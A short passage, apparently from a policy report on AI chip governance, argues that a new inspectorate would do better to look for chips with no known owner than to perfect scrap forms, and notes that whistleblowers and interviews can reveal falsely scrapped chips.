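At first, chips with no known owner would be a larger gap than retirement records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are around a million of these chips worldwide, 20 times as many as Velmark lost in five years. A new inspectorate should probably put more effort into finding them than into perfecting its scrap forms. Retirement records would matter more as chips aged and more of them were retired.

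People may notice things that satellite images can't show. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and available within a year. The most useful witness to false scrapping could be a worker at the shredder who saw that a delivery was 500 chips short.
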